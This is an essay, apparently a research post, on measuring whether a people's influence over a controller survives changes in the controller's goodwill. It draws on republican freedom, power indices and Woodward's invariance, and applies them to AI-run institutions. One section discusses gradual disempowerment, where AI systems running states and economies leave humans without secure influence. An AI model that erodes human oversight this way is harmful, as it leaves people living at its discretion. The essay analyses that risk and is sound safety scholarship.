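# Measuring influence that does not depend on the controller's goodwill

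## Influence that depends on a ruler's goodwill

Political scientists often judge how much influence a people has over its government by comparing what people want with what they get. They call a government responsive if its policy moves in the same direction as public opinion. But an elected official may respond to avoid losing office, while an absolute monarch may respond because he is fond of his people, and may stop when that fondness ends. The outcomes can look the same in both cases. This is an old problem in the philosophy of freedom, and it has recently become a problem for measuring how much influence humans keep as AI systems take over work in firms and governments.

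### Henry and his master

Christian List (2005), in *Republican Freedom and the Rule of Law*, illustrates the problem with three situations in which a man called Henry faces a choice between two options. In the first, Henry is a slave whose cruel master makes the choice for him and ignores his preferences. In the second, Henry is still a slave, but his master is kind and lets him choose. In the third, Henry is a citizen of a liberal country with constitutional rights, and nobody is in a position to interfere with his choice.

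Henry gets whichever option he chooses, both under the kind master and as a citizen. A test that varies only Henry's preference would therefore find no difference between the two cases, however often it was repeated. The difference appears only if the master's mind changes. List points to a nearby possible world in which the master withdraws his goodwill and Henry loses the choice, whereas the citizen has no master whose change of mind would matter.

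Philosophers disagree about whether the kind master leaves Henry free. On the view that Isaiah Berlin made famous, only interference by other people takes away freedom, and Henry suffers none. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) contrasts this view with the less demanding one held by Thomas Hobbes, that an obstacle makes a person unfree only if it blocks the option the person prefers. Berlin saw that, on Hobbes's view, a prisoner could become free by learning to enjoy prison, so Berlin required every option to be open, including those the person doesn't want. His test therefore already considers what would happen if Henry wanted something else.

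Pettit, the best-known modern advocate of the republican theory of freedom, adds the case of a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but can shut any of them at his discretion. People then choose as they wish only because the doorkeeper lets them. The republican tradition goes back to ancient Rome, where the model of unfreedom was the slave with a *dominus*, or master, however kindly. Republicans call the slave's condition domination. In *Domination and Subordination*, a draft for a September colloquium at New York University, Pettit (2026) gives his current definition: a person suffers domination in a choice insofar as another agent has the power to interfere in it at will, or more or less at will. Interference covers removing an option, replacing it with a different one (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. The agent doesn't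 have to use the power. An employer who could fire a worker for speaking out at election time dominates that worker, even if he lets everybody say what they like.

A defender of non-interference can answer that freedom depends on how likely interference is. List mentions a proposal along these lines by Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees, who would treat a freedom as carrying only a certain probability that others will respect it. On this view, Henry is nearly as free as the citizen if his master's kindness is steady and lifelong. Henry would be right to prefer a steady master to a moody one, and Pettit grants that a person has more to worry about as hostility becomes likelier. But Pettit holds that the complaint remains even when the probability is low, because Henry still lives by another man's permission.

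Liberals and republicans disagree partly about the word "freedom". As List observes, most liberals also care about the rule of law, but they count it as a separate good, while republicans build it into freedom itself. The choice of word matters little for measuring influence. There is a factual difference between Henry's position under the kind master and the citizen's in what would happen if somebody else's goals changed, and a measure that gives both the same score does not capture it.

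### Kolodny's objection

The political philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose 2023 book Pettit's draft answers, thinks republicans have misdescribed what is wrong with a life like Henry's. He thinks the wrong is subordination, which means ranking as another person's inferior. Greater power produces subordination only if the stronger party uses it or welcomes having it, or if the weaker party submits to it, for instance by showing fear or gratitude. Kolodny complains that republicans object only to the fact that the master treats Henry badly in "some counterfactual world." He calls this possibilism, and adds that on the republican definition nobody could ever escape domination. Possibilism does sound weak as a complaint against a master, since anyone treats anyone badly in some possible world.

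Pettit replies that "possible" has two meanings. It may be possible *for* an agent to interfere with you, because the agent already has the power and lacks only the will. Or it may be possible *that* some agent will come to have such a power, though nobody has it now. Henry's kind master already has the power, and that is a fact about the actual world, just as a parked car's ability to do a hundred miles an hour is. A citizen whose country might one day bring back slavery should worry about that danger in proportion to its probability, but nobody dominates him yet.

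The reply answers the charge that republicans worry about remote possibilities. It also suggests a good way to measure influence, which is to hold the master's power fixed and vary only what he wants. But it leaves unclear how to treat a president who cannot jail his critics today but could give himself that power tomorrow by signing a decree. Pettit treats an agent who might gain the resources to dominate as a mere possibility of domination. But if gaining them takes only a signature, it is hard to see what the president lacks. It is safer to count the powers a ruler can give himself at will among the powers he already has.

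Pettit and Kolodny also disagree about the remedy, which bears directly on influence. Pettit uses the example of Torvald and Nora, the husband and wife in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, where law and custom give Torvald power over Nora. On his account, if the problem is subordination, it is enough for Torvald to have goodwill and perhaps even regret his legal power, but if the problem is domination, the law has to change. Kolodny could accept this account of his view without embarrassment, since a marriage in which neither spouse acts as the other's superior may well be free of the wrong he cares about. But a standard that the stronger party can meet by being nice can't identify influence that would survive a change in that party's goals.

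### Power and will

The *controller* is the ruler, official, body or AI system whose decisions settle the outcome. Its *disposition* is its goals and its readiness to act on them. Its *capacity* is what it can do if it chooses, given the existing institutions and resources. Henry's cruel master and his kind master have the same capacity but opposite dispositions. If Henry became a citizen, nobody would have that capacity, so nobody's disposition towards him would matter in the same way.

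Disposition and capacity need to be separated carefully. Pettit's 2024 chapter lists several things that make a power to interfere greater or smaller, including how congenial the powerful person finds intrusion. By that standard, a master too soft-hearted to use force has less power than a harsh one. This would be a mistake in measuring influence, because it treats kindness as a constraint and would count the slave of a gentle enough master as secure. A master's soft heart is part of his disposition, while a court that can stop him reduces his capacity, because it limits what he can do whatever he feels.

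### From one person to a people

List moves from Henry's personal choice to politics by comparing two countries. In one, a benevolent absolute ruler gives his subjects plenty of resources and choices, but they have no legal right to any of them. The other is a republic of modest means, whose citizens have fewer choices but hold all of them under a constitution that the courts and the state uphold. Republicans prefer the republic. Somebody who cared only about non-interference would have to prefer the dictatorship, although List notes that liberals may well have other reasons to dislike it. A survey of people's current options would also rank the dictatorship higher.

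Unlike Henry, a citizen cannot expect to get his way alone, because citizens disagree and laws bind the losers too. Pettit (2013), in *Democratic control*, a chapter of his book *On the People's Terms*, therefore looks for a kind of control that citizens can share. In his account, the people control the state only if they have an influence on it that is "individualized, unconditioned and efficacious", and that pushes it in a direction they find acceptable. The requirement that influence be unconditioned excludes the benevolent ruler, whose subjects have influence only as long as he is willing to listen.

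The 2026 draft contains a test for people who lose out from a state decision, such as those living near the site of a new prison. They should have good reason to think that the decision was just tough luck, meaning that the system, working properly, would have reached it even if no official had borne them any ill will. This test already compares outcomes across dispositions, with and without official hostility. Pettit offers it as a sketch, to show that popular control of the state is a coherent idea, and leaves open whether anyone could design institutions that pass.

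Kolodny requires a democracy to give every citizen an equal opportunity to influence decisions, and he allows that this equality can depend on powerful people being disposed to respect it. Pettit admits it is not entirely clear whether Kolodny means conditions like this as constraints that a constitution forces on officials or as ideals that officials ought to live up to. If officials can meet the conditions just by choosing to, then a democracy can satisfy Kolodny's standard even when citizens' influence depends on the officials' goodwill.

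Outcomes must therefore respond to people's preferences both under the controller's present disposition and under other dispositions the controller might have, with the controller's capacity unchanged. The *disposition set* is the range of dispositions across which this is required. Henry the slave meets the requirement if the set contains only kind masters, but fails it if the set includes a cruel one. The requirement is not definite until someone specifies the set, and even then someone must decide how to score a people whose influence holds up well under some dispositions and badly under others.

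Republican theorists face this choice too. Pettit asks only for enough security that people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and he allows that social norms, or the prospect of ostracism, may sometimes provide it without the law. But ostracism would not deter a controller who cares nothing for his neighbours' opinion, so whether it makes anyone secure depends on whether the set of possible controllers includes someone like that.

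### Measuring human influence over AI-run institutions

The question is practical because some AI researchers now want to track human influence with numbers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power, because firms and governments come to find machines more useful than people. They think these institutions serve human wants largely because the institutions need humans. States need taxpayers and soldiers. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its security services, and the staff can refuse orders. A government can grow more independent of its people when it needs them less, as in rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income.

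Nearly any ruler who wants to stay in power has this kind of need, whatever he thinks of his subjects, and AI could remove it. So Kulveit and colleagues are, in substance, worried about secure influence, and one might expect their proposals for measuring it to reflect that.

Their suggested metrics for the economy include AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, and the amount of AI spending that no human supervises. For culture, they would track how much widely consumed content comes from humans and how common and how deep relationships between humans and AI systems become, and test how well AI systems can sway people emotionally. For politics, they propose measuring the complexity of legislation (as a proxy for whether humans can understand it), the role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and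 the security apparatus, and how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms influence outcomes.

These metrics don't distinguish secure influence from influence that depends on a ruler's goodwill. Imagine a state in which AI systems bring in the revenue, patrol the streets and draft the laws, under a small group of people who happen to like doing what voters ask. The effectiveness of democratic mechanisms, the metric closest to influence itself, would be rated high. The figures for AI's role in policing and lawmaking would be rightly alarming, but they would be just as alarming in a state whose AI police could not act against the rulings of independent courts, because they measure how much humans take part. Participation is decent evidence of how much a ruler needs people, so it bears on security indirectly, but it doesn't show whether the controller is constrained or just friendly.

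Kulveit and colleagues' definition of alignment has a similar gap. They define it as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, and a benevolent dictatorship can satisfy people very well. They do recognize the danger in general terms, describing an AI-run state that seems efficient and even benevolent while its citizens become less and less able to affect what it does. They also present their metrics as approaches worth investigating rather than as a finished list. But they never propose checking what value a metric would have if the people or systems in charge came to want something else.

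## Measuring how outcomes respond to preferences under one controller

To find out whether a people would keep its influence under a different kind of ruler, one first has to measure its influence under a single ruler whose disposition stays fixed. The simplest case is a choice between two options. Imagine a ruler deciding whether an empty barracks should become a hospital (x) or a casino (y). Make most of his subjects prefer the hospital, leave everything else alone, and note how likely he is to build it. Then make most of them prefer the casino, and note how likely he is to build the hospital anyway. The difference is the *sensitivity* of the outcome under a ruler with disposition d:

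S(d) = P(x | majority made to prefer x, d) − P(x | majority made to prefer y, d)

If the two probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, S(d) is 0.4. S(d) is 1 if the majority always gets its way, 0 if its wishes make no difference, and −1 if the ruler always does the opposite. The choice of which option to call x doesn't affect S(d), because the probabilities of the two options always add up to 1.

Here, "made" refers to an *intervention* that changes what people want and affects the outcome only through that change. A television campaign that won the public over to the hospital would fail this condition if it also won over the ruler, who might then build the hospital for his own reasons. Nobody can intervene this precisely on a real population, so any real figure for S(d) will depend on assumptions about what else changed.

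S(d) also gives a ruler with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 the same 0.4 as a ruler with 0.5 and 0.1, although the first is far keener on hospitals. It also can't show whether every citizen has a share in the influence, which is part of what Pettit asks for, because the definition varies the majority's wishes as a block. A country with two rival religious communities could score 1 even if the smaller community never won anything.

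### Agreement and luck

Comparing policies with opinion polls measures how often a government does what most people want, not how much its decisions respond to what they want. Suppose most residents want a hospital in nine towns out of ten, and the ruler builds one in every town to enrich his brother, who sells hospital beds. Outcomes match the majority's wishes 90% of the time, but S(d) is 0 because he would have built the same hospitals whatever the residents wanted.

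Agreement tracks sensitivity if both preferences are equally likely and arise independently of the ruler's plans. The rate of agreement is then (1 + S)/2, so a sensitivity of 0.4 corresponds to 70% agreement. But preferences often depend on the person in charge. Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, mentions a slave whose preferences perfectly track his master's. The slave always gets what he wants but may have no power at all. Braham calls getting what one wants *success* and distinguishes it from power, the ability to force an outcome. If somebody changed the slave's preferences but not his master's, the slave would no longer get what he wanted.

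Averaging over many cases does not always separate influence from luck. In 1999, Bernard Steunenberg and two colleagues proposed a power index that scores players by how close outcomes come, on average, to what they want. The economists Napel and Widgrén (2003) object to this index in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, using the example of a group of boys who vote on their leader's proposals for the afternoon. The leader's little brother tags along without a vote. Because the brothers have similar tastes, the chosen activity suits him better, on average, than the boys who vote, so he scores higher on the index than they do. Averaging over more afternoons wouldn't change this, since the brothers' tastes are alike on all of them.

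### Reliably getting one's goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) presents a related idea from AI research. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably, and not by chance alone. The goals must not be foregone conclusions, so humanity doesn't control the sunrise, because the sun will rise whatever anyone does. The paper applies the word "control" to whoever has the goals, so in this sense the people may be in control even though the ruler is the controller.

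These exclusions remove the crudest kinds of luck, but an outcome can still be sensitive to people's preferences without reliably matching them, or the reverse. If public support raises the hospital's chances from 0.1 to 0.4, S(d) is 0.3, so the people have real influence, but they usually won't get the hospital when they want it. If support raises the chances from 0.85 to 0.95, they nearly always get the hospital when they want it, but S(d) is only 0.1 because they would nearly always have got it anyway. Chin and colleagues let the goal-setter and the context determine what counts as reliable, so their definition doesn't settle how to classify these cases.

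Their notion is also wider than S(d). It includes cases where citizens get a clinic by paying for it themselves, whatever the ruler does with the barracks. Chin and colleagues want this breadth because they think humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. S(d) covers only how far the controller's own decision follows people's wishes, which is where goodwill can make a difference.

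### Power as sensitivity

Napel and Widgrén's own proposal is closely related to S(d). They define a player's power over a particular decision as the sensitivity of the outcome to that player. They measure it by comparing the actual outcome with a "shadow outcome", the decision the group would have reached if the player had behaved differently. The player might behave differently by mistake, or because it has different preferences and acts sensibly on them. S(d) uses the second case, with the majority as the player.

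In the simplest example, three people vote on a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of a budget that goes to schools. Each has an ideal number, and under majority rule the middle one wins. The voter with the middle ideal has a power of 1, because any small change in her ideal moves the result by the same amount. The other two have a power of 0, because a small change in either of their ideals doesn't affect the result. Either may still be very happy with it if her ideal is close to the middle one.

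That is power *ex post*, when preferences are known. Power *ex ante*, before anyone knows how a decision will go, is the expected value of ex post power, given what is still uncertain, such as the players' preferences. Several older voting indices are special cases. The Penrose index, for example, is the case where each voter independently votes yes or no with equal probability.

Napel and Widgrén also work through a case that looks more like a ruler facing an assembly. An agenda setter makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to a council of five and needs four votes. If the offer fails, policy stays at 0. A councillor whose ideal is 0.3 will accept anything up to 0.6, which is no further from her ideal than 0 is. The setter can lose one vote, so the councillor with the second-lowest ideal sets the limit on what he can get. If his own ideal lies within that limit, he gets it, and his power is 1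 while every councillor's is 0. If his ideal lies beyond the limit, he offers exactly the limit. The councillor who sets it then has a power of 2, because a small rise in her ideal raises the policy by twice as much. If every ideal is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the setter's ex ante power is 0.625, each councillor's is 0.15, and the whole council's is 0.75.

The council's 0.75 is an average over setters who want hardly any change and setters who want a lot. With the setter's ideal held fixed in the same formulas, the council's power is about 0.16 against a setter whose ideal is 0.2 and about 1.6 against one whose ideal is 1. The council's veto matters most against a setter who wants to go much further than the council, whereas Henry's influence was greatest when his master was kind. S(d) is defined at a fixed d so that such differences stay visible, and any averaging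 over dispositions comes later.

How much sensitivity matters depends on the outcome being measured. Napel and Widgrén point out that a player may have complete say over something he doesn't care about, such as whether to pardon a convict he has never heard of. Similarly, a people could score 1 on street names but 0 on taxes.

### Should a measure of power mention preferences at all?

Braham and his colleague Manfred Holler argue in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* (2005) that a measure of a player's power must not refer to that player's preferences. They define power as a generic ability to affect outcomes. In their view, this ability comes from the game form, which specifies the players, the moves open to them and the outcome of every combination of moves. Adding preferences turns a game form into a game, but they argue that this does not change what a player is able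 to do.

Braham and Holler's main illustration, which Braham also includes in his thesis, is Robinson Crusoe with a solar-powered laptop. Crusoe can read *Treasure Island* or watch a Wagner opera, and he can't stand Wagner. He is still able to watch the opera, so an index of power shouldn't give him zero power to do so just because he doesn't want to. Like Pettit, they count powers that nobody uses. For example, the US Congress can override a presidential veto by a two-thirds majority even if the president never vetoes a bill. If a phobia makes an act impossible for someone, Braham and Holler would remove that act from the list of moves, which gives a different game form.

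This objection mostly doesn't apply to S(d), which measures what would follow if people's preferences changed, so disliking an option doesn't lower their score. Braham and Holler's own account of power is conditional in the same way: if the player wanted the outcome, the player would act, and the outcome would come about. But the objection does hold for unused powers. Suppose citizens have a binding vote but, out of habit or despair, never turn out. Changing their preferences then changes nothing, so S(d) is 0, even though they could decide the matter by voting. S(d) measures the influence people would exert given how they behave, which can be much less than the influence they could exert.

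Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, reply that preferences help to determine what a player can bring about. They agree that a player's satisfaction with an outcome doesn't measure power. But a player's options depend on what others do, and others act on their own preferences and on their guesses about the player's. For example, what Muammar Gaddafi's oil money could buy depended on what other governments thought he wanted to do with imported chemicals. Napel and Widgrén also argue that measuring power takes more than establishing that it exists. Xenon-133, which hospitals use in lung scans, and plutonium are both carcinogenic, but xenon-133 poses a minimal risk while plutonium is very deadly. Measuring how much power a player has requires giving more weight to likelier circumstances, and when players act strategically, how likely those circumstances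 are depends on what the players want. Braham and Holler answered in *Power and Preferences Again* (2005).

Napel and Widgrén are right about the preferences of other players. Braham and Holler expressly set that question aside in their first article, but it is most of the problem for a people living under a ruler. Even an index that mentions no preferences must assume something about how the other players behave. The Penrose index assumes that they decide by tossing coins, which would be an unrealistic assumption about a ruler.

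Another of Napel and Widgrén's arguments is a more serious problem for S(d). They doubt that anyone can draw a clear line between physical and mental constraints, and they quote David Hume, who felt as safe from an armed enemy who feared the magistrate as from an enemy in chains. The distinction between capacity and disposition depends on such a line. Without it, it is unclear whether a ruler who obeys the courts because he dreads prison is constrained or merely disposed to obey.

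It is probably best to split the restraint in two. Whether the courts can imprison Hume's enemy is a fact about institutions, and so about the enemy's capacity, while his fear of prison is part of d. Hume is then safe only if the enemy's disposition includes some fear of punishment, which seems right, since magistrates don't deter everyone. Some cases will remain arbitrary, so anyone comparing rulers has to decide them in advance and stick to the decision.

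### Counting influence in bits

Philosophers of biology have faced a similar problem of measurement. A cell needs many things to make a protein, but its DNA seems to control which protein it makes more finely than most of the others do, much as a dimmer controls a lamp more finely than a switch. They call this fineness *causal specificity*, and it is a separate matter from whether the causal link survives changed background conditions. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, measure it with information theory. Weber, in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, gives their formula:

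I(E; Ĉ) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

C is the cause, E is the effect, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The hat on C means that someone intervenes to set the cause instead of just observing it. The result, the *mutual information*, is how much setting the cause reduces uncertainty about the effect, on average.

For the barracks, C is what the majority wants and E is what the ruler builds. Suppose the majority is equally likely to want the hospital or the casino, and the ruler follows either preference with probability 0.7. An observer who doesn't know what the majority wants has one bit of uncertainty about what the ruler will build, since both buildings are equally likely. Knowing the preference reduces this to about 0.88 bits, so the mutual information between C and E is about 0.12 bits.

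Unlike S(d), this measure works for any number of options. But it has no sign, so it can't distinguish a ruler who tends to do what people want from one who tends to do the reverse. A ruler who follows the majority with probability 0.3 has an S(d) of −0.4 but scores about 0.12 bits, the same as a ruler who follows it with probability 0.7, because an observer who knows what the people want can predict both equally well. Biologists don't need the distinction, since DNA has no preference about which protein is made, but it matters to the people being ruled. Even within the biological debate, *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction* treats mutual information as only one dimension of specificity and adds a second measure.

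The number of bits also depends on how likely each preference is. Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity isn't well defined without a probability distribution over the cause. Weber discusses their example of DSCAM, a fruit-fly gene whose RNA the cell can splice (cut and rejoin) in 38,016 different ways. Assuming that all the variants are equally likely, Griffiths and colleagues calculate 15.2 bits for the splicing. They calculate 0 bits for the DNA because the neurons they compare all have the same DNA, and a cause that doesn't vary gets 0 bits no matter how much the outcome would change if it did.

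Mutual information is also low when a people's opinions are settled, even if the ruler always obeys them. If the majority wants the hospital 99% of the time, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit if the majority is equally likely to favour either option. S(d) is 1 in both cases because it compares what happens under each preference, regardless of how often each occurs.

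Weber's remedy for biology is to count the variation that could normally arise. Counting only the variation that actually occurs makes the result depend too much on which population is studied, and counting everything physically possible includes absurd cases. S(d) doesn't require this choice about the people's preferences when only two are possible, but anyone specifying which dispositions the ruler might have still has to make it.

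### A petition and a binding vote

An example with invented numbers shows how S(d) can change with the ruler. The formulas are linear only to keep the arithmetic easy. Let h be the ruler's hostility to his people, where h is 0 for a sympathetic ruler, 0.5 for a self-interested one and 1 for a hostile one. Nothing else about his disposition varies, so h stands in for d.

Under one institution, the people can only petition the ruler, and S = 1 − 1.4h. A sympathetic ruler does whatever the petition asks. A self-interested ruler grants it when he loses little by doing so. A hostile ruler uses the petition to find out what his subjects would hate and tends to choose that, so S is negative. Under the other institution, the people hold a binding vote that courts enforce, and S = 0.8 − 0.4h. Even with a sympathetic ruler, S is only 0.8, because some votes come too late and courts annul others on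 technicalities. A hostile ruler can stall and appeal, but the majority's wishes still have some influence on the outcome.

| Ruler | h | S, petition | S, binding vote | Bits, petition | Bits, binding vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Self-interested | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Hostile | 1 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The figures in bits assume, as before, that both preferences are equally likely and that the ruler treats them symmetrically. They would be a bad guide here because the petition appears to recover slightly as the ruler goes from self-interested to hostile, and under a hostile ruler it looks exactly as good as the vote.

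Suppose the country has the sympathetic ruler. Somebody who measured S(d) there, with perfect interventions and unlimited data, would find 1.0 for the petition and 0.8 for the vote, and would correctly conclude that the petition currently gives the people more influence. But the two lines cross at h = 0.2, so a fairly small change in the ruler's attitude would put the vote ahead. You can't tell whether the lines cross, or where, from measurements of the sympathetic ruler alone.

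## Causal relations that hold under changed conditions

Under the sympathetic ruler, the petition gives people more influence than the vote does, but it fails much sooner as the ruler's attitude hardens. Philosophers of causation have studied the general problem that a cause may produce its effect in the actual circumstances but not in slightly different ones. Much of their work builds on James Woodward's.

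In Woodward's account, a relation counts as causal only if it survives at least some interventions on the cause. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, use the example of a car's gas pedal. Pressing the pedal causes the car to accelerate because changing only the pedal's position would change the acceleration. Pressing a pedal that has come loose from the motor does nothing, but pressing the pedal is still a cause of acceleration in cars where the connection is sound.

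The connection to the motor is a *background condition*, a factor other than the cause and the effect on which the link between them may depend. Some causal relations hold through large changes in background conditions, and others fail after slight ones. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, calls the fragile ones "sensitive". This sensitivity is different from S(d). A petition to a doting ruler has an S(d) of 1 but is also highly sensitive in Woodward's sense, because it stops working when the ruler stops doting. A safer term is *invariance*, the degree to which a causal relation continues to hold when interventions or background conditions vary. Woodward himself now uses the term "background invariance".

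### A scratch and a promise

In Woodward's most useful example for thinking about rulers, Billy promises to throw a rock at a bottle if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. Suzy scratches, Billy keeps his promise, and the bottle shatters. The scratch made a difference, since the bottle would still be whole without it. But it sounds odd to say that Suzy broke a bottle by scratching her nose. Woodward thinks this is partly because the link between the scratch and the shattering would disappear if Billy were absent or had promised nothing. By contrast, a rock that hits a bottle squarely would still break it at a different time of day, ten feet to the right, or in somewhat warmer weather.

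Suppose that people petition for a hospital, and their ruler has resolved to build whatever they ask for. The petition corresponds to Suzy's scratch, the ruler's resolve to Billy's promise, his order to the builders to the throw, and the hospital to the broken bottle. The scratch and the petition are both real causes, since intervening on either would change the outcome. But neither would produce its outcome if the other agent's resolve disappeared, even if Suzy scratched as before and the people signed the same petition.

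Woodward doesn't discuss petitions, and applying his account to political influence goes beyond what he claims. The closest example to politics comes from the philosopher Joshua Knobe, whose *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* describes Samantha, a girl in a deeply racist society that denies an education to people with dark skin. Her genes therefore affect whether she can read, but only because of how other people are disposed to treat her. The example concerns the effect of her genes rather than her wishes, but that effect depends on other people's attitudes, much as a petition's effect depends on the ruler's goodwill.

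The weight that Woodward gives to human choice provides some support for the extension. In an example he takes from Ned Hall, Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot down Suzy, and Suzy goes on to bomb her target. Many people hesitate to say that Billy caused the bombing. Woodward thinks one reason is that Suzy could have changed her mind. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl suggested that people would hesitate less if preprogrammed drones replaced Suzy and the enemy pilot. Woodward thinks they are probably right, though he treats this as an empirical question. If he is right about human choice, a causal link that runs through a ruler's free decision is a clear case of the kind of dependence people care about.

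Woodward makes the nose-scratching case less puzzling by breaking it into steps, each more stable than the whole. The petition case breaks down the same way. Almost any ruler who orders a hospital will get one, so the weak step is the one from the petition to the order. The number of steps doesn't in itself determine how stable the relation is. A binding vote may pass through a count, a lawsuit and a bailiff, while the petition goes straight to the ruler, but the vote's influence can still be more stable when the ruler changes.

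The courts that enforce a vote also work indirectly, by preventing the ruler from blocking the result, which philosophers call *double prevention*. Billy's protection of Suzy's bomber has the same structure and is fragile, but Woodward shows that double prevention can also be sturdy. The bacterium *E. coli* makes the enzymes it needs to digest lactose only when lactose is present, because lactose disables a protein that would otherwise block their production. This works reliably across the bacterium's normal environments. So protection isn't weak just because it is indirect. But judges can change their minds, as Suzy can, so a vote that is safe from the ruler's moods may still depend on the moods of the judges.

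A long record of success doesn't show that a relation is robust either. Woodward points out that a generalization may hold without exception in the actual world but fail under a tiny change. *Invariance*, a blog post about experiments on causal judgement, distinguishes generalizations that will hold when circumstances change from those that will hold only if they stay the same. If a ruler has granted petitions for forty years, that record is compatible with either kind of generalization.

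Woodward argues that a causal relation that holds under a wider range of conditions is preferable because it gives more control. He imagines a murderer choosing between a poison that kills almost anyone and a poison that kills only under special conditions, but is even deadlier when those conditions hold. If the murderer can't tell whether the conditions hold and can't bring them about, he may do better with the first poison. People choosing between a petition and a vote are in much the same position if they know little about their next ruler. But if they are certain that their ruler will stay kind, the argument gives them no reason to prefer the vote, whereas Pettit would say that they still live by his permission. Woodward's account can therefore explain what robust influence is and why it is useful to people who face uncertainty, but it doesn't settle whether the kind ruler's subjects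 are free.

### Stating the requirement

The requirement on influence can now be written as a condition on S(d). Let D be the disposition set and t a threshold above 0. People's influence is invariant across D, to the level t, if

S(d) ≥ t for every d in D.

The ruler's capacity stays fixed throughout.

S(d) departs from Woodward by giving equal weight to what the ruler does under each of the majority's possible preferences. When judging whether a causal claim is fragile, Woodward gives most weight to whether the effect would still follow if the cause occurred, and less to whether it would still be absent if the cause were absent. He thinks this matches how people ordinarily judge causes. But the ruler who built hospitals in every town to enrich his brother meets the first criterion very well, even though the people have no influence over him.

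The choice of threshold t can change which institution is more robust. With t at 0.5, the petition (S = 1 − 1.4h) meets the requirement for rulers up to a hostility of about 0.36, while the binding vote (S = 0.8 − 0.4h) meets it up to 0.75. With t at 0.75, the petition meets it up to about 0.18 and the vote only up to about 0.13. The lines cross at S = 0.72, so the petition is more robust for thresholds above that. Above 0.8, the vote fails under every ruler, even the sympathetic one. A high threshold therefore favours an institution that gives people a lot of influence under a few rulers over one that gives them moderate influence under nearly all.

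At the other extreme, t could be barely above 0, so that people's wishes only have to push the outcome in the right direction. Some theories of probabilistic causation have a very similar rule, the *unanimity condition*, which requires a cause to raise the probability of its effect in every background condition in the population of interest. Woodward regards this as a very strong demand for invariance. Even with t this low, the petition fails if D includes the hostile ruler, because his S is −0.4.

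Woodward also allows the looser question of whether a relation holds in most background conditions, given some way of measuring how many there are. The formula could likewise use "most" or an average instead of "every", but either change requires weights on the dispositions as well as a list of them.

### A ruler can matter without weakening influence

The requirement doesn't ask that the ruler's disposition have no effect on outcomes. To see why, let w be 1 if the majority wants the hospital and 0 if it wants the casino. The probability that the ruler builds the hospital is then

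P(hospital) = a(d) + S(d) × w,

where a(d) is the probability that he builds it even though the majority wants the casino. A ruler's tastes can change a(d), which makes the hospital likelier or less likely whatever people want. They can also change S(d), which is how much people's wishes matter. Statisticians call a change of the second kind an *interaction*, because the effect of one factor (what people want) depends on the level of another (what the ruler is like). The requirement limits only the interaction.

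| Ruler | P(hospital) if the majority wants it | P(hospital) if the majority wants the casino | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen on hospitals | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Averse to hospitals | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Obliging | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Indifferent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Replacing the keen ruler with the averse one lowers the chance of a hospital by 0.4, whatever the majority wants. Patients would have good reason to object, but public support still raises the chance by 0.4, so people have lost none of their influence. Replacing the obliging ruler with the indifferent one removes all of their influence, although the average chance of a hospital across the two possible majorities stays at 0.5.

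The requirement indirectly limits the ruler's own effect, since probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. If people's wishes always shift the probability by at least the threshold t, then changing the ruler's disposition while people's wishes stay the same can shift it by at most 1 − t. The rulers in D could still differ by as much as 0.6 in how likely they are to build a hospital that the majority wants if the threshold is 0.4, but they couldn't differ at all if it is 1.

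Rejecting an institution because it shows some interaction would also be a mistake, since nearly every political institution works better under some rulers than others. The important questions are how far S(d) falls and under which dispositions. Woodward makes the same point about genes and environments, which interact in producing almost every trait. He disagrees with biologists who conclude from this that neither can be more important than the other. In his table of four genotypes and four environments, every genotype produces different traits in different environments, but one produces the same trait in three of the four environments, while another produces a given trait in only one.

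### Breadth and guidance

There are two ways to replace a fragile causal claim with a more stable one, and only one helps people under a ruler. The new claim can have more *breadth* or more *guidance*, as Blanchard and colleagues call these virtues. A claim is broader than another if it holds in every background condition where the other holds, and in others too. A claim is more guiding than another if it specifies conditions the relation needs that the other leaves out.

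The example for breadth is a gene that makes people take risks. "This gene causes bungee-jumping" holds only where bungee-jumping is available and affordable, while "This gene causes risk-taking" also holds in places where the same people would drive recklessly instead. The example for guidance is cholesterol. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" is unreliable because high-density cholesterol is largely harmless. "High low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" is better because it excludes the cases where the first claim would mislead, though it applies to exactly the same cases of heart disease.

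"Petitions get hospitals built" is an unreliable claim. "Petitions get hospitals built when the ruler is sympathetic" is far more reliable and so gives better guidance, but the people remain just as dependent on the ruler's sympathy. Even a complete and correct list of the circumstances in which a people's influence holds would not make that influence more secure. The requirement that S(d) stay above t across D means that the influence must hold across a broad range of circumstances.

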